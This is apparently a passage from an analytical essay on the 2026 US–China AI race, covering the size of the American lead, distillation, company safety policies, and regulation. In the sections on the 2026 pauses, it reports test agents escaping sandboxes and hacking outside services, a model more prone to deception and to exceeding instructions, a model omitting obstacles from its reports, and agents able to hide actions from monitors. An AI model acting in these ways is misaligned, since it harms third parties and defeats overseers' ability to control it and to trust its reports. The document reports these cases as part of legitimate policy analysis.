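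The main result from Shenzhen was a promise by Trump and Xi, reported by Bessent on 20 November, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope is unclear because Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target might break the first version of the promise but not the second. He didn't explain how either country would check compliance.

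His account of the summit didn't mention a separate session of the dialogue. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day the leaders met, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The United States and the Soviet Union held talks on nuclear weapons during their arms race, so the AI dialogue is weak evidence on whether the United States and China want the same thing. Bessent said the military promise had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called for American labs to keep their lead. The talks are better evidence that both governments see some dangers they would rather avoid together. An agreement to hold back would require that shared concern, but neither government is ready to make one. In Shenzhen Trump rejected anything that would "control or stifle"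 the technology, and when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed such appeals as "fearmongering".

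## How large the American lead is and whether a lead lasts

Bessent called for American labs to keep their lead but didn't say how long it was. Estimates published in 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months. They differ mostly because they measure different things. Claim 3, that being first brings a lasting advantage, also depends on how quickly rivals learn what the leader knows and whether the leader could do anything decisive before they catch up.

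### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Every model at the top of this index since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 151.6, a mark that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

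Most of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. The best American models are closed, meaning they are available only through their developers. The gap between the two types is therefore a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones from January to May 2026, or six if catching up requires a higher score. The true gap is probably larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on unpublished tests and American companies don't release everything they have.

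DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model level with American models that were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which used some unpublished tests that developers can't practise for, found it eight months behind American models. CAISI probably has a political agenda, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimates a smaller gap for that model, at six months overall and four months in hacking.

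In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared models only on hacking. It found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on short tasks and a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | American and Chinese models, many subjects | 7 months on average |
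| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Closed and open-weight models, many subjects | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five subjects | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, several subjects | about 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Closed and open-weight models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

Other reports make the gap look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes it as almost completely closed, and Caixin Global (2026) cites a figure of 2.7 per cent from that report. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent in October on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4.

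These percentages are differences in score, and they shrink when a test becomes too easy for all the models. On a well-known science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93 per cent. On a newer test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, CAISI measured 21 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 57 per cent for Mythos Preview. Someone can therefore argue that China has caught up, or that it hasn't, by choosing which test to cite.

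It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from its range of 6 to 10 months during most of 2025, while Epoch AI found that the gap between open and closed models had grown slightly, from three months to four. In May, The Decoder contrasted the widening gap reported by CAISI with a fairly steady one in the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models.

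By late November 2026 China seemed to be losing ground. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and forecasts that the gap could reach nine months. On Artificial Analysis's index the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, though a recent change in the index's method had lowered Chinese scores a little. Still, the better measurements put the American lead at roughly four to eight months, so China has not caught up, but the lead is shorter than the multi-year one Aschenbrenner hoped for.

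### How often first place changes hands

Leads among companies are even shorter. In March 2025 Google took the record on Epoch AI's index from OpenAI and lost it 16 days later. By Epoch AI's later scores, first place went from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and back to OpenAI in March. Several of these changes were by a point or less, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the two companies were often practically level. Anthropic was first on Artificial Analysis's index in July and again in late November.

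Chinese developers also overtake one another. Between April and July 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each released what was probably China's strongest model at the time. The subtitle of *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three champions with a "rotating cast of dozens" in China. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026).

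Companies that lose first place evidently don't go out of business. Arbel and Tokson think this is because AI has few network effects, the advantages a product like Facebook gains from having more users. A business can switch to a cheaper or better model, though Arbel and Tokson admit there are good arguments on both sides about whether this will last.

Followers can also compete on price. One long simulated attack in UK AISI's tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but many customers don't need the best model. For example, The Decoder reports that Cursor, an American company, built its coding model on a Chinese open-weight one.

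This is a problem even for the mild form of claim 3, which depends on customers finding it hard to switch. Lock-in is more plausible for Nvidia's chips, as defenders of chip sales to China argue.

### How knowledge leaks

Arbel and Tokson argue that racing ahead often helps competitors catch up, because AI knowledge is hard to contain. Sometimes the leader gives it away. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies also release whole models. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

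Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, and spies can steal other secrets. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI models sit in networked data centres owned by private companies, which are easier targets than nuclear secrets in government vaults. They know of at least one breach at a major AI company. Companies that are racing may also spend less time on security, which would make it easier for rivals to steal their technology and catch up.

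The most disputed channel is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. A rival might send an American model a million difficult programming problems and train its own model to reproduce the answers. The rival doesn't need the American model's weights, and it avoids some of the expensive trial and error that went into producing good answers. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies also accused Chinese developers of distillation. Several Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

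A developer that depends on distillation will find it hard to overtake the model it is copying. It would also have less to copy if the leader slowed down. An American pause of three months might therefore shorten the lead by less than three months, which matters for the comparison of *D* with *L*. How much less depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on copying, which nobody outside those companies knows.

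Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and developers now hide more of their models' reasoning. If these changes slow Chinese progress, copying was probably important. But the United States restricted Chinese access to rented chips a few weeks later, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases for lack of chips. It will be hard to separate the effect of the chip restrictions from that of the defences against copying.

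### From o1 to R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released early versions of o1, its first reasoning model. Earlier models began answering at once, while o1 worked through a problem in many intermediate steps and did better when it had more time. Researchers had long suspected that this might work. OpenAI kept its method secret, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the release revealed the most important fact, that the approach worked on a large scale. Competitors could now invest in it with much less risk.

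DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after the first of OpenAI's o1 reasoning models appeared. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, above the small o1-mini (136.6) but below the full version of o1 released in December (142.7). The index's record was rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap between R1 and the full o1 equalled about three months of progress.

DeepSeek may not have needed OpenAI's hint. It previewed R1 in November 2024, only ten weeks after o1-preview, and may have started work on it before o1-preview came out. If so, the two companies had the same idea at about the same time. That would make a long lead just as hard to keep, because secrecy can't stop a competitor from making its own discoveries.

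Arbel and Tokson think o1 moved the contest from computing power, where American companies were strong, to algorithms, where Chinese researchers could compete. Amodei, in his essay on DeepSeek, instead expected the advantage to return to whoever had the most chips. He thought several companies could make good reasoning models in early 2025 because the technique was new and nobody had spent much on it yet. Since then the American lead has neither disappeared nor grown to years, which doesn't clearly support either view.

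### Leads that lasted for decades

Not every technology spreads quickly, and Arbel and Tokson themselves give two counterexamples. One is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light to print the tiny patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is still the only one selling the machines. The other is stealth aircraft. America's F-117 was in service by 1983, but China's first stealth fighter didn't enter service until 2017.

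In both cases, a country that knows the principle still needs specialised factories, enormous investment and engineers whose skills come from years of practice and are hard to write down. By contrast, an AI model is a file, and someone who steals it can run it the same day on suitable hardware.

However, that hardware is made with lithography machines, so slow-moving lithography limits what a country can do with fast-moving AI. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lasting lead would have to come from chips, lithography, data centres and electricity. If they are right, releasing models a few weeks sooner does little to secure one.

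### How AI research could make a lead permanent

The best argument for a lasting lead, which also underlies the dominance doctrine, is that AI will take over AI research and each improvement will speed up the next. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would produce a durable advantage unless growth were exponential, and they expect diminishing returns. But even exponential growth wouldn't be enough on its own. Suppose that a rival follows the leader's exact path six months later, and that the leader doubles its capability in the first six months. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's under three invented patterns of growth.

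| Leader's growth | After 6 months | After 15.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the same amount each month | 2 | 1.4 |
| Doubles every 6 months | 2 | 2 |
| Each doubling takes a third less time than the last | 2 | 8.5 |

If AI capability grows by a fixed amount each month, a six-month lead matters less and less. If capability doubles every six months, the leader stays twice as capable as its rival. The lead becomes overwhelming only if the doublings themselves speed up, and the leader could then use its advantage before the rival reached the same stage. Growth like this can't continue forever, but it might last long enough for the leader to act.

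The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI research isn't yet self-sustaining in this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all claim that their models already speed up their research, according to The Decoder. If these gains were compounding, progress should be accelerating, but the highest score on Epoch AI's index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The largest American companies roughly doubled their spending on AI in 2026, so AI's help may so far have done little more than offset the growing difficulty of the research.

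A straight line on an index isn't conclusive. Nobody knows exactly what one point is worth, and an acceleration would show up first in unreleased models. Chinese developers make the claims too, so America might not be the only country whose research speeds up.

Computing power would matter even more if AI did the research. A country that stole the best model would still need chips to run thousands of copies of it, and the United States has far more chips. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, one of Nvidia's new Rubin chips can do up to 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. China could partly compensate with more chips and more electricity. In 2024 it added generating capacity equal to about a third of the American total, a huge amount for one year. Arbel and Tokson exaggerate when they write that it added more than the entire American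 total.

### Using a lead before it disappears

A short lead looks most usable in hacking. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports another test of 41 tasks, in which Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in about 20.

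A government with that advantage could break into a rival's networks, perhaps including its AI labs. But the simulated network had nobody defending it, and Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI treats the gap mainly as time for defenders to repair their systems before similar abilities become freely available. A country that used its lead this way would be safer, but it wouldn't gain a permanent advantage.

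Arbel and Tokson point out that to make a military lead permanent, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They think politicians who mean this by "winning" should admit it. The technology writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, doubts that America could keep superintelligence to itself, as it failed to do with the atomic bomb, unless superintelligence gave it a decisive advantage immediately.

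Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy article, adds that being first with the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War but perhaps much less in the Cold War. The same lead of a few months can therefore matter a great deal to a country at war and very little to one that only wants to deter its rival.

### Why a short lead can both weaken and strengthen the pressure

If rivals always catch up within months and nothing decisive can happen before they do, racing achieves little. The leader gets some extra sales and influence, then has to race again with the next model. In that case, a government could let a competitor go first without much fear, as Google and OpenAI repeatedly have to.

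If AI research might suddenly accelerate, the same six-month gap puts more pressure on both sides. The leader could lose the race by pausing at the wrong moment, and the follower is close enough to think it can win. Both would feel less pressure if the gap were five years. We therefore can't tell how strong the pressure is from the short American lead alone, because it also depends on whether people expect research to accelerate, and how soon.

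American officials have cited both a large lead and a small one as reasons not to regulate AI more strictly. Trump cited America's lead when he postponed the review of new models in May 2026. In July, after Kimi K3 had reached the top of a coding leaderboard, David Sacks argued that the United States couldn't risk slowing down through excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Each argument makes some sense on its own, since a large lead can be worth protecting and a small one can be easy to lose, but together they rule out stricter regulation whatever the size of the lead.

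## Whether rivals make AI developers lower their safety standards

Politicians can use a lead of any size to argue against regulation, so their arguments are weak evidence of how strong the competitive pressure is. Developers' conduct is better evidence. If competition forces developers to be less careful, one would expect them to weaken their safety policies or cut their tests short as rivals catch up, and a company that slows down alone to lose ground. The two best-known developers have loosened their policies, but in 2026 both also slowed parts of their work.

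### Rushed research in structural biology

Competition can lower the quality of research, as Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Race to the Bottom*. The two economists studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first team to publish a shape gets extra credit. The field's public archive, the Protein Data Bank, includes objective measures of each structure's quality.

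Hill and Stein modeled scientists deciding how long to work on a project. More time improves the result but increases the risk that another team will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most teams, so the model predicts that scientists will rush these projects most and do them worst. To test this, they estimated how important each protein structure looked before anyone had solved it. The more promising structures did attract more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality.

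Hill and Stein found that the pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. If it arose only because important proteins were harder to study, these scientists' most promising structures should have suffered just as much. Clancy, an economist who writes about research on innovation, concludes that competition needn't produce hasty work if scientists have different incentives.

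Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, which is less than $200 million a year even at the higher figure. In an earlier study of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams who came second were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish their work, though they did worse in the leading journals. Scientists rushed even though the winner didn't take everything, and AI companies could also rush without believing that the first to build AGI will dominate the world.

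We can't infer from the study how large the effect is in AI. Repeating the research can fix a blurry protein structure but can't undo a cyberattack or a leaked weapon design. Biologists who hurry also risk little beyond their reputations, while an AI company might face lawsuits and lose customers, so it has an extra reason to be careful. The biggest difficulty in measuring the effect in AI is that no archive scores how carefully each company tested its models, and no frontier developer is indifferent to being first, so researchers have no comparison group.

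### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Without such data, we have to rely on individual decisions as evidence. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the most serious risks from its models. The company said the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

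Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem" when it eased its safety restrictions. It wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company mentioned "heightened competition" and also blamed a lack of effective regulation. The policy doesn't name the competitors or specify whether they are American or Chinese.

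This resembles a race to the bottom, but Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". No careless competitor had forced it to choose between pausing and staying in business. In May 2025 it had introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, on its own and at what it called reasonable cost. Anthropic gave up the pledge because of pressure it expected, which is weaker evidence of a race to the bottom than a failed attempt to pause would be.

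Competition wasn't the only reason, either. When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) described three problems with the old one:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had become dangerous enough to require new safeguards. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
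- The American government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.
- A single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. RAND, for example, considers it currently impossible to protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and thinks it would probably take help from the national security community.

A company with no competitors would also have the first and third problems, but it could stop until it had solved them without falling behind. Competition therefore still helps to explain why Anthropic no longer wanted to promise to stop.

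Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay, but in fewer cases. The promise covers models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risks are under control. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a "significant lead". This company rule compares *D* with *L*, again without a figure for *L*. American companies have overtaken one another for first place so often that Anthropic may rarely be able to claim such a lead.

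The company also promises to delay if every competitor with a comparable model can show that the model is safe and Anthropic can't yet match them. It makes no such promise for the case in between, where a careless competitor is close behind. If Anthropic goes ahead and cites the risks from other companies' models as part of its justification, it must publish a comparison with those competitors. If this argument plays a major role, its board and an oversight trust must approve the decision. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still had an appendix on competitors.

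In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. He considers "competitive pressures" an oversimplified explanation for the policy change, but not a wrong one. The change may also have affected competitors, because a company considering its own pledge could now point out that even Anthropic had not kept one.

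### OpenAI's clause on rivals and its shorter tests

OpenAI had already allowed itself to loosen its requirements in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Like Anthropic, OpenAI didn't name a specific rival.

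Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safety standards in response to rivals. The conditions are fairly strict, and because OpenAI has to announce any adjustment, outsiders could hold the company to those conditions. Still, other companies can see from the clause that OpenAI's standards depend partly on theirs. If several developers had similar clauses, one careless release could allow them all to lower their standards.

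Reports of shorter tests are more direct evidence, since they concern what OpenAI did. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. The Financial Times wrote in April 2025 that some testers had days instead of the months they once had. A company in a close race would have good reason to shorten its tests. But OpenAI had also automated many of them, and a computer can finish in a day what would take a team weeks. The shorter time shows that OpenAI was in a hurry, but we would need to know which dangers the tests missed to say that its standards had fallen.

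### The pauses of 2026

By early 2026, both companies had reserved the right to be less careful if others were. But over the following months they held back several training runs and a finished model. The table lists the main cases they have confirmed. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Reinforcement learning is a later stage that rewards the model for good results.

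| Made public in 2026 | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning | several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | until 1 October |
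| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | permanently, with GPT-6.2 Astra released instead on 17 November |
| 24 November | Anthropic: one stage of pre-training | unknown |

OpenAI's first pauses followed two events. In July, AI agents it was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit severe flaws in real software or carry out complex attacks on well-protected targets.

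OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development, so the company was following its own rule when it slowed Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's decision six months earlier to drop its own pledge. OpenAI kept its rule, so competitive pressure did not make keeping such a rule impossible.

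Forlini calls this the first time OpenAI paused any development for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a smaller step the company had already taken, suspending internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the August measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If a set of tests uses $100 million of computing, monitoring would add about $20 million. This expense tests the company's resolve more than a two-week pause does, because it recurs every month and competitors can save money by monitoring less.

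The next pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with internet access blocked. Before the restart, teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the new environment and revealed flaws for OpenAI to fix. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI risks, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses from that review that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

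### The model OpenAI scrapped

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra at a bad time commercially. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. Between those dates, OpenAI confirmed that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

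This is good evidence that a frontier developer can hold back a finished model while its competitors release theirs. However, customers don't want software that misreports its work or does things they never authorised, so the model's faults may have made it a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. A harder test would be whether a developer would withhold a model that customers would love but that makes bioweapons easier to build.

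Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. OpenAI could just as easily have released the model, and its next decision may depend on how far ahead its competitors are.

The replacement doesn't seem to have been much safer than the model OpenAI was already selling. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. The newer model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic, because he thinks a more capable model needs better scores just to be as safe as before.

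### Whether slowing down cost OpenAI its place

The pauses so far have been too short to show whether a developer that slows down alone loses ground. Progress on Epoch AI's index is about 14 points a year, or about half a point every two weeks. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so its customers waited at most seven weeks longer for an update. At the same rate, seven weeks of progress is just under 2 points. A company that fell that far behind could easily lose first place, but it would stay in the leading group.

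OpenAI trailed Anthropic on Artificial Analysis's index in late November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than the $1.4 trillion it had reportedly sought in September but much more than the March figure of $852 billion. Investors may have lowered the valuation because of the company's delays, the security failures that caused them, or something unrelated.

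Anthropic had slowed parts of its own work, so it isn't an example of a careless company that overtook a careful one. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian summary of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic delayed a stage of pre-training to improve security and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models access to the internet. Meta says it also delayed a model. When several leading companies slow down at about the same time, none falls far behind the others, even without an agreement.

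A developer that withholds a finished model loses sales but can still use the model for its own research. According to Exame, a mathematician recently used a research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Competitors can't distil a withheld model, so withholding it may even protect the developer's lead. A pause in training is therefore better evidence of restraint than a cancelled release, but the training pauses of known length lasted only weeks.

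### Why the companies slowed down

The security incidents are the most obvious explanation for the slowdown. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it listed the incident first among its reasons for slowing down. The September pause also followed an escape, though GPT-6.1 Astra failed ordinary tests before its release. This explanation is compatible with real competitive pressure, because a frightening incident gives a developer more to lose by going ahead. These incidents were apparently frightening enough to outweigh the disadvantage of a few weeks' delay.

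Liability probably played a part. A company whose agents attack other people's computers has to worry about lawsuits and prosecution, and OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Fear of liability would explain why OpenAI blocked internet access and isolated its test environments, but it explains less well why the company would monitor the reasoning of models that can no longer reach outside computers.

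Publicity is another possible motive, since calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. When OpenAI slowed Astra down, Sam Altman was already promising to make it generally available, and the company began releasing it less than a month later. But OpenAI could have had the publicity without stopping any training or paying for so much extra monitoring, and the news that its agents had hacked another company was bad publicity.

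The planned share sales could make the companies either more or less careful about safety. Bloomberg described Anthropic as days away from its stock market debut in mid-November, while OpenAI had postponed its own until 2027. Investors like growth, which is a reason to release models quickly, but another escape just before a share sale could be very expensive. If the companies were being careful mainly to protect the sales, they would be likely to become less careful afterward.

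Employees' accounts suggest the worry is genuine. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' discussions, and some employees said that unreleased models had become harder to control and that the public might never get some of them. The companies were debating whether to keep future models inside their labs or stop training more advanced ones. They hadn't decided on a general halt, and OpenAI released three versions of GPT-6.2 in the week before the article appeared.

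The incidents best explain the timing, and the other motives made caution easier or more attractive. This doesn't mean that competition had become weak. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company's new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". We don't yet know whether OpenAI will keep them if a competitor without similar requirements takes a clear lead.

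### The calls to pace the frontier

Developers have asked for a slowdown that also covers their rivals. After the Hugging Face attack, leading safety experts signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter calling on countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. OpenAI adopted the word "pacing" for its own pause in August, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to build tools for coordination "across labs and across countries". At the same briefing, he spoke of urgency about similar development outside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, he said developers might need to slow down as AI does more of the research and becomes harder to monitor, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (2026).

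Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" three days after that report. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

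These promises are much smaller than the essay's title suggests. An evaluator inside a company can tell the public what the company is doing, but doesn't by itself make the company train models more slowly. Amodei put the evaluators first and left the pace to coordination, as we would expect if he thinks his company can be more open on its own but can't slow down much unless others do too.

OpenAI takes a similar position. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports pacing through collective action among developers, together with government measures that "shift incentives" and make monitoring easier. OpenAI promised detailed proposals soon. On 22 November Pachocki went further and argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers can reliably control them, though this wasn't a company commitment.

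The companies' requests fit the structural view, but their conduct shows that they still have some choice under competitive pressure. They have accepted delays of a few weeks and large monitoring costs without waiting for a common rule. They have not made a similar commitment to pause for six months or a year, which might erase a lead over China as well as over one another.

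## Whether safety regulation costs a country its lead

A government could require the longer delays that companies won't promise. Opponents of regulation argue that this would hold back American developers while Chinese ones caught up. They rely on claim 4, that safety rules slow the leader enough to matter, and on claim 5, that governments should therefore cut the rules.

### The argument for cutting the rules

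Senator Ted Cruz, in *Will AI's Future be American?* (2025), takes the early internet as his model for AI policy. He writes that both parties chose a "light-touch approach" in the 1990s and that decades of American technological dominance followed. He fears that Colorado, California and other states will now create a patchwork of rules that "only Big Tech, with its armies of lawyers and lobbyists, can navigate".

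Cruz objects mainly to rules written for AI before there is evidence of harm. His SANDBOX Act would let a company ask the government to waive or change a federal rule for two years. The company would have to limit risks to health and consumers and report incidents, and ordinary criminal, contract and consumer law would still apply.

The White House has the same worry about timing, and in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA database, 2025) it calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Neither Cruz nor the White House estimates how many months the US would lose to a particular rule.

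Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, made a more detailed case in his 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness. He found that the EU had about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators, according to Lawfare. Heise online's *Draghi competition report* quotes his concern that overlaps between the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, "could undermine" European AI. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) quotes him saying more bluntly elsewhere that "we are killing our companies".

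But Draghi called the aims of both laws praiseworthy and wanted simpler rules that fit together. He also wanted more computing infrastructure (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025) and criticized European companies' reliance on bank loans, which don't suit risky ventures (Tech Policy Press, *Draghi's European Competitiveness Report*). His report supports simplifying regulation much more than removing it.

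### Why Europe fell behind

European companies make up less than 4 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, and American ones 73 per cent. The law professor Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that this gap is real but denies that European regulation is the main reason for it. She names four other causes:

- Europe's digital market is still divided along national lines, so a start-up can't easily expand across the continent.
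- Its capital markets are underdeveloped, which makes it hard to pay for growth.
- Its bankruptcy laws punish failure, which discourages people from taking risks.
- It has no active policy for attracting skilled immigrants.

The United States is strong in all four areas. If Bradford is right, Europe could repeal its technology laws and still have few large technology companies.

She acknowledges that other scholars disagree. Anupam Chander credits Silicon Valley's success partly to weak privacy law and to rules that protected internet companies from liability. Tal Zarsky thinks that if the whole world had followed the EU's earlier privacy directive, "we might not have had Facebook, Gmail, or Amazon". PYMNTS's *EU Faces Critical Innovation Gap, Draghi Report Urges Antitrust Reforms* reports that the economist David Evans thinks the usual explanations, such as a divided market and too little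 venture capital, are insufficient. He blames reliance on regulation, along with a cautious culture and a lack of technology hubs.

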